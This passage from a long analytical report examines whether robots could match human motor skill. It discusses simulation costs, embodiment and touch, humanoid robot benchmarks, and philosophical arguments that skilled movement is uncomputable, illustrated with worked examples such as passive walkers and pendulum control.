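Suppose that researchers discover a new chemical process in every synapse and that each arriving spike sets off a chain of reactions. Suppose also that a simulation has to follow the chain in enough detail to make it 1,000 times more expensive. Carlsmith's central figure becomes

10¹⁵ × 1,000 = 10¹⁸ operations a second

An H100 processor performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the modest precision such a simulation needs, so the discovery raises the requirement from one chip to about 1,000. The simulation would need six or seven 72-chip racks of the newer Blackwell chips that data centres run in 2026. The 1,000 H100s would use about 700 kilowatts, or 35,000 times as much power as a brain. No robot could carry them, but a robot could connect to them by radio, with a slightly longer delay.

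A mechanism that multiplied the computation needed by a million would require a million H100s and 700 megawatts, or a very large data centre for a single robot. Multiplying it by a billion would require about a fifth of the electricity that the world now generates. These are best-case figures, because processors rarely reach their top speed and often spend time waiting for data from memory. These requirements don't change whether a machine could match human movement in principle, and they apply only to builders who choose to simulate the mechanism.

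The worm shows that computing power is often not the obstacle. Running Beniaguev's seven-layer network for each of the worm's 302 neurons would take about 6 × 10¹² operations a second, less than 1 per cent of an H100's capacity. Yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations, because nobody knows enough about the real worm's neurons.

### When the answer would change

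A mechanism that multiplies the computation needed for a simulation by a fixed factor, even an enormous one, leaves the simulation possible in principle, but one that doubles the computation with each component involved can make it infeasible. Suppose that a neuron's output depended on 300 synapses in such a way that each additional synapse doubled the work of simulating it. The simulation would need 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and more than any amount of money could make feasible. The computation needed to simulate many interacting quantum particles on ordinary computers tends to grow this way, but none of the mechanisms described above has this effect. If one did, engineers might still, as Chalmers suggested, build a device that used the same process.

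Movement also has deadlines, which matter less for thought. A computer may still play chess well if it takes an hour to plan each move, but it has to plan a catch before the ball arrives. More processors help only if the work can be divided, and some steps have to wait for the result of the previous one. Neurons work in milliseconds, so the brain has time for roughly 100 successive steps in a correction that takes a tenth of a second. A processor running at a billion cycles per second completes 100 million cycles in that time, or a million for each of the brain's steps.

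A hidden mechanism could cancel that advantage if it involved far more than a million successive events per millisecond and no shortcut could predict their result. Molecules in a cell do collide that often. But heat jostles molecules at random, so a grip that depended on the outcome of each collision would vary at random too. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg's argument that a brain so sensitive to microscopic events would behave erratically, and a person with such a brain would struggle to hold a cup reliably.

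## How much of motor skill lies in the body and the sense of touch

Dendrites, drifting chemicals and electric fields belong to the nervous system, but holding a cup also takes muscle, bone, tendon and skin. This suggests an objection to premise 4, the claim that a machine combining the known kinds of process would perform at human level. A complete account of the brain, or even a perfect copy of it running on a computer, could still lack much of what makes a person skilful.

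The quick answer is to add muscles and skin to the list along with neurons. But some versions of the argument cover only the brain, or little more. Takahashi's relies on neural connections alone, and Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation would need only some of the body. How much these versions leave out depends on how much the body contributes to motor skill.

Embodied cognition, the family of views that ties intelligence to the body's interaction with its surroundings, includes two different claims about motor skill. The causal claim is that the body helps produce skilled movement, as a good racket helps a tennis player. The constitutive claim is that the body is part of motor intelligence. If that is true, a brain in a jar would lack the intelligence itself as well as the means of using it.

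### What a command does depends on the body

Chiel and Beer (1997) argue in *The Brain Has a Body* that adaptive behaviour depends on interactions among the nervous system, the body and the environment. The body filters signals entering the nervous system and alters the effects of commands leaving it. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) likewise hold that behaviour is never merely the product of an internal controller.

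Chiel, Ting and colleagues (2009) report in *The Brain in Its Body* that when one muscle in a cat's hind leg contracts, the direction in which the foot pushes against the ground can vary by as much as 180 degrees, depending on the forces at the leg's other joints. The same command to the same muscle can therefore push the foot in opposite directions, so even a perfect recording of the nerve signal wouldn't show which way the foot pushed.

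The body also affects the timing of commands. When researchers removed the clusters of neurons that control feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, the isolated neurons still produced the feeding pattern, but each phase lasted longer. Chiel and colleagues infer that in a whole slug, signals from the moving mouthparts trigger the next phase.

So an account of the brain alone is incomplete, and more neuroscience of the same sort wouldn't complete it. The missing information is mostly mechanical, such as the lengths of bones and the angles at which muscles pull. The result about the cat came from a computer model of the leg, which suggests that this information could easily be given to a machine.

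### Walking downhill without a motor

In morphological computation, the shape and material of the body help produce a movement without a command from a controller. Pfeifer, Iida and Gomez (2006) present the idea as a way to design robots and to understand animals. The best-known example is the passive-dynamic walker, a set of solid legs and joints that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer.

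Tad McGeer began work on passive-dynamic walking machines in the late 1980s. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such machine with two legs and knees that could move in three dimensions. At each step, the body tips forward over the standing leg while the other leg swings through like a pendulum. The machine loses some energy when the swinging foot hits the ground, and the legs then switch roles.

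A simplified model shows why the walker keeps a steady pace. Let *E* be its energy of motion just after a foot lands. During the next step, the slope adds an amount *G*, and the impact leaves a fraction *r* of the total:

next *E* = *r* · (*E* + *G*)

If the slope adds 3 joules per step (*G*) and the walker keeps 0.7 of its energy at each impact (*r*), the energy settles at 7 joules, because 0.7 × (7 + 3) = 7. If a shove raises it to 9 joules, the next three steps bring it to 8.4, 7.98 and 7.69. A faster walker loses more energy at each impact, while the slope always adds the same amount, so the walker slows down again. An engineer could get the same result with a speed sensor, a motor and a program. The model ignores sideways falls, and a real walker topples if the shove is too big.

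These machines can't walk on level ground, where gravity supplies no energy. Collins, Ruina and colleagues therefore built three robots on the same principle, with small motors or other power sources in place of the slope. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (2005) reports that the robots used less control and less energy than other powered robots, and walked more naturally.

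Engineers compare such machines by dividing the energy used by the weight moved and the distance covered. The result is about 0.2 for a person walking at a comfortable pace and was roughly 3.2 for Asimo, the humanoid that Honda unveiled in 2000. A 70-kilogram walker would use about 140 kilojoules per kilometre at the human rate and 2,200 at Asimo's. A person's muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy into mechanical work, so the figure for mechanical work alone is about 0.05. A passive walker gets the same mechanical energy for its weight and distance from a slope that drops 5 centimetres for every metre travelled.

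Machine Design's *They walk like men* attributes the difference to Asimo's method of controlling the angle of every joint at all times, with motors that had to respond faster than human muscle. The article adds that Cornell University's robot, one of the three, rivals human efficiency. But it was much less versatile than a person. According to BioEd Online's *Robots toddle along with human efficiency*, it and the Delft robot could only go forwards.

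The walkers are good evidence for the causal claim but weak evidence for a mechanism that stops machines from matching people, because engineers reproduced this part of walking before anyone fully understood how the nervous system controls the rest. Robots can also walk without reproducing it. Brooks observes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that people store energy in springy tendons such as the Achilles and reuse it at the next step, whereas present humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors. Early versions of the humanoid Digit had fibreglass springs, but a commenter on the essay who appears to work for its maker, Agility Robotics, says that motors can now imitate the springiness.

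The substitute is dangerous when a stiff robot starts to fall, because its motors put a lot of energy into the legs, which can injure anyone nearby. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy to move in the same way. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

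### Muscles resist before a reflex can

An active muscle behaves partly like a spring, so it pulls back harder when something stretches it. This resistance needs no new signal from the nerves, so it starts before even the quickest reflex.

Standing upright shows why that helps. Treat the body as a weight balanced at a height *L* above the ankles, and let *s* be the share of gravity's toppling effect that stiff ankles cancel. For a small angle of lean θ,

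d²θ/d*t*² = (*g*/*L*) · (1 − *s*) · θ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *L* at 1 metre and completely slack ankles, a lean that has got under way doubles about every 0.22 seconds. If stiffness cancels 80 per cent of the toppling effect, it takes 0.5 seconds to double. The nervous system still has to correct the lean, but a correction that arrives 100 milliseconds late now does much less harm.

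Chiel and colleagues describe a simple robot with realistic nerve delays, in which changing the mechanics of its stance could have the same effect on balance as changing the feedback. They also report that muscle stiffness affects how precise the feedback must be and whether the robot has to take a step to recover. Since mechanics and feedback can substitute for each other, a robot with no muscles could compensate with faster feedback, which the servo loops in its joints already provide.

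An emulation has less freedom because a copied human brain would have learned how much to brace a particular pair of legs. Its commands would be wrong for stiff electric legs until it adapted.

Computers can learn to control muscles, at least in simulation. Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023), in *SAR*, used a model of the human hand in which 39 muscles move 23 joints. This is harder than controlling a typical robot, because muscles only pull and one muscle may bend several joints. They first trained a program on a simple task and noted which muscles tended to contract together. Neuroscientists call such groups synergies and think that the spinal cord uses them. The program then learned to handle 100 objects by using these groups along with individual muscles. It succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for programs that learned without the groups. The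 result concerns only the control of a human-like hand. Building one is a separate problem, since no motor yet matches muscle in every respect.

### Whether the body is part of the intelligence

None of this evidence establishes the constitutive claim, because something can help a skill without being part of it. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) offers a way to argue for the claim. The paper defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is what something would do in the right conditions, as a fragile glass would break if dropped. The paper argues that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include its surroundings, other agents and tools.

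They illustrate this with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light a bulb that someone screws in. The battery can produce a current, the wire can carry it and the socket can pass it on, but no one or two of them can light a bulb, so only the whole has the disposition to light bulbs. Reaching is similar, in that a brain can send commands and an arm can pull, but neither can fetch a cup alone.

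Most people would say that a pianist with both wrists in plaster still has the skill to play the piano and just can't use it at the moment, which suggests that the skill is in her brain. A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that her brain keeps only part of the skill, and that she regains the rest when she can use her hands again. The disagreement is about what counts as part of the skill. In the illustration, the socket is part of the system, while the bulb is only needed for the system to show what it can do. Her hands could be like either one, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle which.

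The argument about machines doesn't depend on the answer. A robot has a body, so anyone who accepts the constitutive claim can compare a whole robot in a kitchen with a whole person in the same kitchen. Barack and Jaegle also deny that intelligence is a mechanism. They argue that if it were, any difference in mechanism would make a different intelligence, yet people with quite different brains can be equally intelligent. They allow that artificial neural networks may be intelligent too, which fits functional replication well. Only a stricter version of the constitutive claim, which requires a living body, would exclude robots, and that version belongs to enactivism.

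On their view, however, a perfect brain emulation with no body would have no motor intelligence. They also conclude that intelligence is specific to tasks and contexts, and that no single scale can compare one agent's intelligence with another's. "Human-level" would then make sense for buttoning a shirt in a particular room, but not for motor intelligence in general. The argument's conclusion would have to be restated for a long list of tasks and places, though a machine could still match people on every item.

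### What a fingertip reports

The sense of touch seems to be the hardest part of the body to replace. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, according to a 1979 review, cited by Brooks, of Roland Johansson's work. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of them, so the five fingertips hold nearly a third of the total. The four types of receptor differ in whether they keep firing while the pressure lasts or fire mainly when it changes, and in whether they cover a small or a large patch of skin.

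| Nerve ending | When it fires | Patch of skin | What it detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkel | While pressure lasts | Small | Shape and texture |
| Meissner | When pressure changes | Small | Faint vibrations as an object starts to slip |
| Pacinian | When pressure changes | Large | Vibrations that reach deeper tissue |
| Ruffini | While pressure lasts | Large | Stretching of the skin |

Scientists have since found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch, including those for temperature, pain and itch. Proprioception relies on other sensors, including muscle spindles, which respond to a muscle's length and how fast it stretches, and Golgi tendon organs, which respond to how hard it pulls.

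Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden made two videos that show how much people rely on their fingertips. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She tries repeatedly to take a match from the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches and gets one out, but fumbles as she turns it round. Brooks reports that she takes about four times as long to light a match this way. She could see normally throughout, and still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles.

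The demonstration shows that a practised skill depends on touch, but it is weaker evidence that the task itself requires touch. The woman had used her fingertips all her life and had no time to learn another method, yet she eventually lit the match. A reader of Brooks's essay notes in a comment that a person who loses a familiar source of information may struggle, while a program trained from the start on other information may not.

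### People who have to do without

People who lose sensation permanently have time to learn another method. Ian Waterman lost all touch and proprioception below the neck after an illness in 1971, when he was 19. His muscles still worked, but he couldn't tell where his limbs were without looking, and at first he couldn't even sit up. Over many months, he taught himself to sit, stand and walk by watching his body and planning each movement. He never regained the ease of ordinary movement. Walking took constant concentration, and he fell if the lights went out.

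Sight and effort were therefore a partial substitute for proprioception, restoring the ability to walk in the light but not in the dark or while thinking about something else. People need proprioception to move as well as people ordinarily do. But it can't be a blocking mechanism, because a machine can reproduce it fairly easily. Sensors in a robot's joints measure joint angles directly, and many modern motors give a good estimate of the force they exert.

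Robots are further behind on touch itself. Another commenter on Brooks's essay cites Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but holds down a job, as proof that people can manage without it. Brooks replies that she has built a remarkably independent life, but that her dexterity in videos is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. He can reach into the inside pocket of his bag without looking, recognise several objects by feel, and pull out the one he wants, which someone with no sense of touch can't do, however long she practises.

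### Why Brooks thinks robots are learning from the wrong data

Brooks uses the science of touch to argue that the humanoids now in development won't become dexterous. Many of their makers rely on end-to-end learning, in which engineers give a neural network raw inputs and the desired outputs, and the network learns everything in between. The companies Figure and Tesla have said they will train robots largely on videos of people doing chores. End-to-end learning has had three great successes, in speech recognition, image labelling and language, but Brooks argues that the inputs in all three were far from raw.

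Engineers usually process the signal from a microphone before feeding it into a speech recognition system. They might measure it 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the result into overlapping pieces 25 milliseconds long, and separate each piece into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone companies, which needed to know how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.

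For images, the program first puts the camera's stream of numbers back into a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours. The early layers of the network then detect the same patterns everywhere in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each position. This design goes back to research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models first split text into words and parts of words from a vocabulary of some 50,000. GPT-3 turned each of these into a list of 12,288 numbers, which place items with similar uses near one another.

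People developed recording, photography and writing so that others could hear, see or read something at another time and place. Machine learning systems for sound, images and text build on those technologies. But there is no established way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Brooks concludes that it is probably a mistake to try to teach machines dexterity before researchers can do this.

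Brooks's three examples of success with engineered inputs don't prove that such inputs are necessary. The engineering in the language case was light, since a program picks the word parts by counting how often they occur, and many newer vision systems work with less built-in structure than the networks he describes. One of his readers points out another problem with the language example. Critics used to say that a machine could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never seen or touched. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him too. Video might likewise contain more about touch than he expects.

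Even if Brooks is right about video, his argument is about a missing technology that researchers have begun to work on. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 centimetres from her own. The robot's fingers copy hers and record what they touch, while she feels the forces at its joints. Li (2025) presents FACTR, a system that also lets remote operators feel force. If such devices supply the right data, Brooks's reason for pessimism no longer holds. He gives no reason in his essay to think that touch is beyond machines in principle.

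He also has a commercial interest in people doubting humanoids. His company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses, and he writes that investors have asked why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over most human jobs. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the makers of humanoids have much more money at stake in the opposite view.

### A human brain in a robot's body

A direct way to find out how much of the gap between people and robots is due to the robots' bodies is to have a person control the robot. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake says that roboticists who blame the hardware are making excuses, because a robot with a human operator is "incredibly capable". The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example from 2024, when Tesla's Optimus robots worked as bartenders. Their bodies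 were good enough for the job, but people apparently controlled them remotely because their software wasn't.

Operating a robot remotely helps show whether its body or its program limits it, because a person replaces the program while the body stays the same. If the operator can do something that the robot's own program can't, the program is at fault. But the operator also loses some of her own sense of touch and dexterity. Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) lists the usual limits: she can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, has no sense of touch, and, Holson guesses from videos, can place things only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. He mentions exceptions to each, such as a company whose robots work to within less than a centimetre.

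An operator is therefore worse off than the woman with the numbed fingertips, who could still feel the match through the rest of her hand. When an operator fails, the fault could be in the robot's hand, its sensors or the link between them. A success is much easier to interpret, because it shows that the robot's body is good enough for that task and that the task can be done without touch.

Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, chose 15 household tasks that he thought would be too hard for robots with these limits. They included turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter, using a key and peeling an orange. He allowed a robot ten times as long as he had taken. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, as Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test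 for humanoid robots* reports.

The robots had no force sensors. Operators performed each task by remote control, perhaps hundreds of times, and a neural network learned to imitate them. Holson had thought that using keys and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. He now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. His explanation is that a wrist camera shows the rubber on the fingers bending, or the knife pressing into the bread, and the network can estimate the force from that. If so, the robots partly substituted sight for touch, as Waterman did.

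For these tasks, Tedrake seems to be right. Operators must have been able to do them through the robot's body, or the robots would have had nothing to imitate. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots succeeded on their own only 52 per cent of the time on average. A network that lacked the company's usual training on other robot tasks never completed a task and got 9 per cent of the way on average. Since that training made such a difference, a good part of the remaining unreliability probably comes from the software. Holson warns that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take ten times as much data.

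The robot failed two of the hardest tasks because of its body. It had to hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, but its gripper was too wide to go into the sleeve. It also couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules didn't allow. With that gripper, a perfect copy of a human brain would have failed at both tasks. Physical Intelligence says it should make the gripper narrower in the next version.

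Holson's next set of tasks, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, requires a more capable body. One is to catch a thrown egg, which a robot can't do slowly. Another is to throw a yo-yo, which has to roll off the fingers with a flick of the wrist. The roboticists Quanta Magazine interviewed mostly expect to need better touch sensors, and hands that are strong but light and yielding. None of them thought robots would need a breakthrough in materials, such as artificial muscle.

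Cameras won't help with Brooks's bag or with keys at the bottom of a pocket. Scientific American asked Holson how robots would manage there without touch, and he said nobody knows yet. Touch sensors for robots exist, but he describes them as delicate, expensive and far behind cameras.

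## Arguments that skilled movement cannot be computed

Some philosophers and scientists argue that no computer program can produce skilled action, or the intelligence behind it. If they are right, premise 3 or premise 4 is false, and no advance in neuroscience or engineering would change that, including better touch sensors or computers that can run more detailed models of neurons.

Computer scientists have proved that some well-defined problems are not computable. Something is computable if a digital computer can work it out, to any required accuracy, by a step-by-step procedure. The most famous problem that is not computable is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. It asks for a checking program that can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that runs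 the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this second program either way, so no such checker can exist.

Skilled movement is unlikely to be uncomputable in the way the halting problem is. The halting problem covers infinitely many programs, while a movement takes a limited time and depends on signals of limited precision, because noise in the nerves hides very small differences. Consider a controller that receives 100 yes-or-no signals ten times a second. In one second, it can receive any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of signals, or about 10³⁰¹. A table that lists a suitable response to each sequence would be a program. The universe has too few atoms to build that table, so a real controller needs a much shorter procedure. But because the table is possible in theory, the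 theory of computation doesn't by itself rule out the behaviour. Someone who thinks machines can't match human movement has to show that every shorter procedure fails, that nobody could find one that works, or that finer signals matter after all.

### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most researchers tried to make machines intelligent by writing down facts and rules for them. Applied to movement, his objection is:

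1. A computer can act skilfully only by following rules that someone has stated.
2. Skilled people don't act by following rules, and nobody could state rules that would produce the same actions.
3. So no computer can act as skilled people do.

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) supports the second premise by describing how adults learn skills. A new driver is taught a rule, such as to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. Later she also goes by the sound of the engine, which is hard to put into words. A competent driver who leaves a motorway too fast has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, while an expert slows down without weighing the options. A beginner at tennis tries to keep the racket perpendicular to the court, but an expert feels her arm move to the right position and may not know what angle the racket made. Dreyfus adopts the philosopher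 Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that a skilled person's body moves to relieve a sense of tension, without the person picturing the result.

One objection to the second premise is that the expert's brain may follow rules she isn't aware of. But even if the second premise is true, the first is false, because a neural network can learn to steer from examples, by adjusting the strengths of its connections, without anyone stating a rule for steering. The computer does follow rules, but they are arithmetic rules for updating the network rather than rules for driving. Dreyfus accepts this, and writes that such networks show how past experience can shape action without stored memories of particular situations. He also repeats Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of the film responds to the forces on it, although no bit contains a plan of a sphere. A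 computer can work out the bubble's shape by calculating how those forces affect each bit.

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus goes further and endorses a theory of the brain that someone had already programmed. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits recognise smells, thought that brain activity settles into low points in an "energy landscape", much as a ball rolls into a valley. If *x* is the state of the brain and *E* is its energy, a simple version is

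d*x*/d*t* = −d*E*/d*x*

The state moves downhill by following the slope at its current position, without storing the location of the lowest point. If skill works this way, a computer can follow the process.

Dreyfus's main objection later concerned generalisation. Everything resembles everything else in some respect. A white cup is like a bowl in shape and like a tooth in colour, so a network that has learned to grasp one cup could generalise in countless wrong ways. Dreyfus argues that people generalise in similar ways because they have similar brains, their bodies lead them to encounter things in a similar order (objects within reach come early and often), and similar results satisfy them. A network without a body does not share the last two with people.

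A related difficulty is what AI researchers call the frame problem. A system has to tell which of the many things it knows matter now, and which change when something happens. Dreyfus describes people in a classroom who ignore the chalk dust in the corners but open a window when the room gets too warm. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age and past performance, but may recognise that an allergy to goldenrod matters this time. Dreyfus thought a brain that works as Freeman described could tell what is relevant, but that a computer model of it would also need a detailed model of a body like ours, along with our needs, pleasures, pains and culture.

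This later objection is relevant to motor intelligence, which includes choosing what to do. For example, a robot wiping a table should notice that a pan behind it has started to smoke. But Dreyfus lists what a machine would need without showing that it couldn't have those things. A robot already has a body with a front, a back and a limited reach, so it doesn't need to model those. Dreyfus dismisses the rest of the list by predicting that computers with detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world", which is a claim about what is practical. The objection also assumes that the robot must care about the pan for human reasons, but the robot only needs to turn off the stove in time.

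### Whether a robot needs something at stake

Enactivists think that caring is essential to intelligence. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism's actions bring about a world that has significance for it, and that its mind doesn't build an inner picture of a ready-made world. A standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. Enactivists call this activity sense-making.

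They argue that intelligence requires sense-making, and that only a system that keeps producing and maintaining itself can make sense of anything, because things can go well or badly only for a system that could otherwise cease to exist. Ordinary robots don't maintain themselves in this way, so by this argument they are not intelligent. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) made the requirement for sense-making stricter. A system might produce itself until it broke down, so he also required it to detect when it is approaching the limits of its survival and act to move away from them. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws a similar contrast between algorithms and living things, which can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

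How much this matters for movement depends on what the first claim means. It may be a definition of intelligence. Suppose a robot dresses a patient as gently as a good nurse does. An enactivist could say that nothing matters to the robot and that it only imitates the nurse's intelligence, while accepting that it can dress the patient. Jaeger's word "mimicry" fits this reading. This report defines motor intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, so the enactivist would not be denying that the robot has it.

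The claim may instead be that having nothing at stake might make a machine perform worse, because it will eventually meet a problem its designers didn't foresee and have no reason to respond. A person with a blister changes her walk without being told to, while a robot with a worn knee may keep walking until the joint fails. Engineers can give the robot sensors for heat, wear and battery charge and program it to protect itself. Enactivists reply that self-protection is still the designers' concern, not the robot's. That seems true, but people don't choose to feel pain either, and it isn't clear why the origin of a goal should affect how well a machine pursues it.

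Di Paolo's own work is some evidence against the causal claim. In 2000, he described simulated robots that moved towards lights. Each robot's artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity left a set range. When he swapped the robots' left and right sensors, they first turned away from the light, but many eventually learned to approach it again, although he hadn't prepared them for the swap. The robots didn't produce or repair any part of themselves, so this kind of adaptation didn't require life, though one simple task can't show that every kind is possible without it. Even if the causal claim is true, it might not rule out robots that continually rebuild their own parts, because most enactivists care about how a system is organised, not what it is made from.

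### Cracking a coconut with an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use similar ideas to argue for a limit on what machines can do. Their argument depends on affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent with particular goals and abilities. A step affords climbing to an adult but perhaps not to a baby. A screwdriver affords tightening screws, opening a tin of paint and wedging a door. The argument has four steps:

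1. General intelligence requires an agent to discover new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce results from the categories it starts with.
4. So no algorithm can discover a new affordance, and no machine that runs on one can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. In their scenario, a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and find that the block is hard and sharp. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot could know that these properties are useful and that the block's ability to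 slide to the left is not. If the solution takes several steps and nothing indicates progress until the last, they think the robot can succeed only by luck.

This is a good description of why improvisation is hard, and the second step seems right, but the third is doubtful. A robot's program has to specify the signals the robot can receive and the commands it can send, just as people have a fixed set of muscles, but it doesn't have to specify the uses of objects. If an arm has seven joints, each with ten possible torques, and the program chooses a new combination ten times a second, it can send 10³⁵⁰ different sequences of commands in five seconds. Some of them lift the coconut and bring it down on the corner of the block, even if nobody has ever thought of the block as a nutcracker.

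Roli and colleagues would say that the robot is only searching a space that its makers defined in advance. They compare this to building with Lego bricks, which fit together only in certain ways, and human creativity to having sticky tape and a cutter as well. But a robot in the real world can also use tape and a cutter, and its commands will have physical effects that its programmers never listed.

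The robot still has to find a good sequence among 10³⁵⁰, far too many to try at random. It can narrow the search by learning to predict what happens when objects collide. If it has learned from eggs and cups that hard corners break brittle things, it can guess before moving that the block might open the coconut. The guess relies on resemblance, so the robot doesn't have to deduce the new use from the old one. The guess may be wrong, as people's guesses often are.

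In reply to examples like this, Roli and colleagues say that a learning machine's categories are implicit in its algorithm and training, and that its designers choose what counts as success. But if "implicit" covers everything a system could come to learn, a baby's later discoveries are implicit in her brain and upbringing too. People also take goals from others, as when someone opens a coconut because a friend asked her to.

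The argument also runs together two claims that sound alike:

- For every formal model, there is some behaviour that it leaves out.
- There is some behaviour that every formal model leaves out.

The endless uses of an engine block support the first claim, but only the second would make some human movement impossible to compute. Roli and colleagues conclude that computers can't perform all the behaviours of organisms, yet they also write that one can always extend a model to include a behaviour that doesn't fit. A machine extends its model in this way when it learns. It will always miss something, but so will any person, just as few people would think of keeping wine in an engine block.

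Roli and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not agents, because their inputs entirely determine their outputs, with no contribution from the "historicity of internal organization". One participant in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that this phrase just means memory, which trained networks have. The objection is partly fair, since a robot that remembers dropping a glass can grip the next one differently. But Roli and colleagues mean more than memory, because an organism's internal organisation also maintains the organism, which brings the argument back to the enactivist view of life.

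They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their account explains more about living things than an algorithmic account does. Even if that is true, a robot that imitates improvisation well enough will still be able to do tasks such as opening a coconut.

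### Predicting a pendulum and balancing one

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2023) argue on mathematical grounds that human-level AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

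According to the reconstruction, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. That would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain accurately, and the argument is that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can build such a model of a complex system. By "complex", Landgrebe and Smith mean, among other things, that a system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and that averages leave out important information about it. They say that even approximate models must fail, because the errors grow exponentially. They consider the world in which a machine would have to act complex too, and count turbulent water among the simplest examples of a complex system.

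Rapaport replies that the claim about prediction could mean either that nobody knows how to model complex systems or that no method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence supports only the first. They describe the failures of current methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. They don't offer a proof, like the one for the halting problem, that any successful method would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport also points out that a textbook they cite describes complex systems as algorithmic.

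Even if the brain is impossible to predict, a machine probably doesn't have to emulate it. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, without considering rockets. He also thinks they set the standard too high. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

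A pendulum illustrates why a machine can control something whose path it can't predict. If one rod hangs from the end of another and both swing freely, the motion can be chaotic. Suppose any error in a prediction grows tenfold every half-second. An error of a thousandth of a degree in measuring the starting angles would grow to 1 degree after a second and a half, and to 100 degrees a second later. Predicting the path for another half-second would take measurements ten times as precise.

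Control engineers often demonstrate balancing a double pendulum like this upright, with one rod above the other, on a motorised cart. The controller measures the angles perhaps 100 times a second and moves the cart to correct any lean. If errors grow at the same rate as before, they grow by less than 5 per cent between measurements, so a rough prediction is good enough.

The equations are simplest for a single rod. Let θ be a small angle of lean, *a* the strength of gravity's toppling effect, and *u* the correction from the cart:

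d²θ/d*t*² = *a*θ − *u*

The controller can set the correction according to the lean and how fast it is changing, so that *u* = *b*θ + *c* · dθ/d*t*. The equation then becomes

d²θ/d*t*² = −(*b* − *a*)θ − *c* · dθ/d*t*

If *b* is larger than *a*, and *c* is positive, the lean dies away as though a spring and a brake were holding the rod. The engineer doesn't need to know *a* exactly. If she thinks it is 8 when it is really 10, setting *b* to 20 still works. Balancing two rods takes more measurements and more careful settings, but the method is the same.

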